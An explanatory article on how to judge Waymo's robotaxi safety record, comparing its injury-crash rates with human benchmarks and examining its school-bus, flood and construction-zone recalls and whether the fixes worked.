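| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
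| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's highest crash rate is less than twice its lowest, while the highest human rate is more than three times the lowest. The percentage reduction therefore depends at least as much on the human drivers in each comparison as on Waymo's cars.

### The insurance institute's study

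In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by car insurers. They used federal crash reports up to December 2024, when Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles. They counted 64 Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

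Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Its 95% interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it, which gives almost no evidence about whether the cars did worse there. The San Francisco figure comes from 25 crashes, enough to narrow the interval to roughly 4% to 58% below the human rate.

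The study is a preprint and relies on mileage figures from Waymo. Waymo drove more than 80% of its current total miles after the study period ended.

### How to compare a driverless car with human drivers

A fair comparison matches the roads and places where people and autonomous cars drive. Both comparisons exclude human freeway driving. Waymo starts from crashes in the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figures include Oakland.

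This choice makes a large difference in San Francisco, where human drivers' injury crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the institute's. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below the human rate in its comparison and 47% below the institute's. Only Waymo corrects for unreported crashes, and the same correction would raise the institute's human rate to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap between the two human rates probably comes from the choice of streets, although the years and data sources also differ. Waymo's weighting is reasonable because a taxi spends much of its time on crowded streets, but the 90% figure depends heavily on it.

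Neither comparison fully matches light or weather. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that the cars drive worse in the dark or that they drive more at night. Without mileage by time of day, nobody can calculate a crash rate for darkness from these records.

A fair comparison of crash rates between autonomous vehicles and human drivers requires the same reporting threshold for both. During the study period, autonomous vehicle companies had to report almost any physical contact, while drivers in California and Texas generally had to report only crashes that caused an injury or at least $1,000 of damage. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened under manual control. Driverless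 Waymo cars accounted for 372 of the remaining 736. Counting all 372 would have given Waymo 7.4 crashes per million miles, about 80% more than human drivers.

The researchers instead read each description and judged whether a person would have called the police. These judgements are subjective, and 39 of the 64 crashes counted for Waymo were "maybe" cases. But about 203 of the 372 incidents would have had to be reportable for Waymo to match the human rate, so mistakes in judgement are unlikely to explain the difference.

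NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the recorded human injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes it reports would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

Two crash rates are comparable only if both count crashes or both count crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make the fleet look much worse than it was.

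Both comparisons include crashes that the other driver caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was or might have been the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Comparing those 10 with every human crash would be unfair, because human drivers are also often hit through no fault of their own. Leaving out crashes caused by others could also hide a problem, such as a car that brakes unexpectedly and gets hit from behind. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice and were rear-ended 13 times. Their rate of being rear-ended was 40% below the human rate, but the uncertainty interval extends to 3% above it.

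Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. That makes them suitable for estimating what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary driving, but not for showing that the taxis drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Car age alone doesn't seem to explain the difference in safety. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than the general driving population and 90% fewer than recent car models.

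Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 crashes. However, Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, is as large as its reduction in injuries.

A crash record can span software changes. Waymo, for example, combines miles from many software releases. Teoh and colleagues' figures show 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so chance could easily explain the difference.

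A long driving record also can't rule out a fault introduced by a later software update. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The software release that led to its school-bus recall is dated August 2025.

### Smaller records

Tesla's robotaxis had nine reported crashes in about 500,000 miles in 2025, or one per 56,000 miles. The exact 95% Poisson interval for the expected number of crashes is 4.1 to 17.1, so the true rate could be anywhere from one per 122,000 miles to one per 29,000 miles.

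The human rate in the institute's study is one crash per 246,000 miles, which is outside that range. This doesn't show that Tesla's cars crashed more often than people, because this comparison doesn't put the nine reports through the same screening. If only two of the nine would have led a human driver to call the police, the range would widen to between one crash per 2.1 million miles and one per 69,000 miles, which includes the human rate. Tesla employees in the cars could also intervene, so the record doesn't reflect fully driverless operation.

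Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had 53 incidents in the institute's final sample, of which 10 were or might have been serious enough to report to the police. There were no matching mileage figures, so a rate per mile cannot be calculated for those 10 crashes.

### Failures in unusual conditions

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct buses, and after the release some of them stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

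By mid-January 2026, the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, some of them after the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

One of the later cases had a different cause. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The November fix may have corrected the software fault described in the recall, but it could not have prevented the worker's error.

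In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but kept going (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely.

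A month later, another empty car drove onto a flooded road during a storm, and Waymo paused service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), the company said the Atlanta flooding began before forecasters issued a flash-flood advisory. An operator can keep its cars away from floods only if it knows where the floods will be.

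Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times on three days in April and May 2026, including five times in Phoenix on one day and seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area on another (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same construction zone, so these entries are far from independent.

All the affected cars had new software by June 29. But in November, California barred Waymo from its freeways over a series of construction-zone incidents. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, for which it is still developing a remedy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also describes a separate recall, issued after a collision. The car had followed a police officer's directions, and the officer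 was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo completed the update for that recall on November 6, too recently for crash records to show whether it works.

Counts of injury crashes leave out failures that delay traffic without causing a collision. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, some Waymo cars stopped at intersections with dark traffic lights and held up traffic.

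### How the averages and the failures fit together

Waymo can have a low average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in unusual conditions because those conditions make up so little of its driving. Suppose a condition accounts for one mile in 100,000. Waymo would have driven about 2,700 miles in it. Even if serious crashes were 1,000 times as common there as they are on average, the expected number in those miles would be only 0.03, so Waymo's total of three serious crashes would almost certainly be the same.

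As with the delivery robot in glare, the average could be quite different in a city with another mix of conditions, such as one with frequent flash floods.

Waymo estimates that its cars were in 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have been. A few dozen school-bus violations, none involving a collision, don't change that number, but they do show that the average crash rate is poor evidence of how the cars behave around school buses.

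### Has a particular fix worked?

Complaints can fall after a fix because cars meet the condition less often, even if they behave no better. Waymo's months without a school-bus citation include the summer holiday, when few school buses run. The useful measure is illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, calculated separately for each software version.

Waymo said its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations in Austin that school year, most by human drivers, but human drivers also far outnumbered Waymo's cars. Comparing violations per encounter would help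 settle the question, but none of these accounts gives the number of encounters for both groups.

Even good encounter data may leave doubt about whether a software fix worked. Suppose the old software passes illegally in 12 of 1,000 encounters and the new software in 4 of 1,000. If the fix had done nothing, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The comparison would be weaker if the second 1,000 encounters took place on quieter roads.

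A gradual rollout can help with matching. Waymo installed its school-bus fix over 12 days, so cars with the old and new software were on the road at the same time. If an operator randomly chooses which cars get an update first, both versions face similar streets, buses and weather. But 12 days would probably provide too few encounters to measure a rare failure, and it would be hard to justify leaving a known danger on public roads for longer to collect data.

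Targeted retesting is a better way to get enough trials. The operator can replay recorded encounters in simulation, then stage new ones on a closed track with different buses, road layouts and traffic. By the earlier calculation, 299 independent encounters without an illegal pass would support a claim that the rate of illegal passes is below 1% in those conditions. The test also has to include the remote workers, since one of them caused the January failure. The operator can then check encounters on public roads for problems the staged tests missed.

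A restriction on driving needs a different test. If Waymo's cars enter fewer floods because they stay parked in heavy rain, the service is safer but the cars are no better at handling floods. The operator should report how many trips it cancelled and how often a car still reached floodwater.

The public record contains clearer evidence of remedies falling short than of remedies working. The interim flood restrictions did not keep every car out of floodwater, and the school-bus update did not end the violations. One case is more favourable. NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of 22 incidents after two recalls, including one for cars that failed to avoid gates and chains (Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation*). The closure shows that the regulator was satisfied, but it doesn't measure how often the updated cars hit gates.

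### What regulators ask for

NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires companies to report crashes, but not the miles their cars drive. Since June 2025, its damage threshold has been closer to the one for human drivers, which should leave fewer trivial contacts to sort through. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA also require monthly mileage by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also recommend clearer records of who or what was controlling the car just before impact. With those changes, researchers could calculate crash rates for companies such as Zoox, but to measure robustness they would also need mileage in conditions such as rain and darkness, and counts of how often the cars encounter things such as school buses.

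In a recall, the company must describe the defect and the remedy. NHTSA asked Waymo for a further report on the flood recall because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy. However, Waymo's reports on school buses and construction zones give no failure rates from before or after the fix. The school-bus report mentions "successful validation" without describing the tests or their results.

NHTSA also plans performance standards for automated driving. Average crash rates alone would miss most of the failures described above, so the standards would need separate tests for rare conditions, with some of the tests hidden from developers.

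Other jurisdictions set broader safety targets. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver used in Waymo's comparison. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet meets this target from road data alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. The EU rules therefore also rely on scenario tests, audits of the manufacturer's safety process and reports from vehicles already in service.
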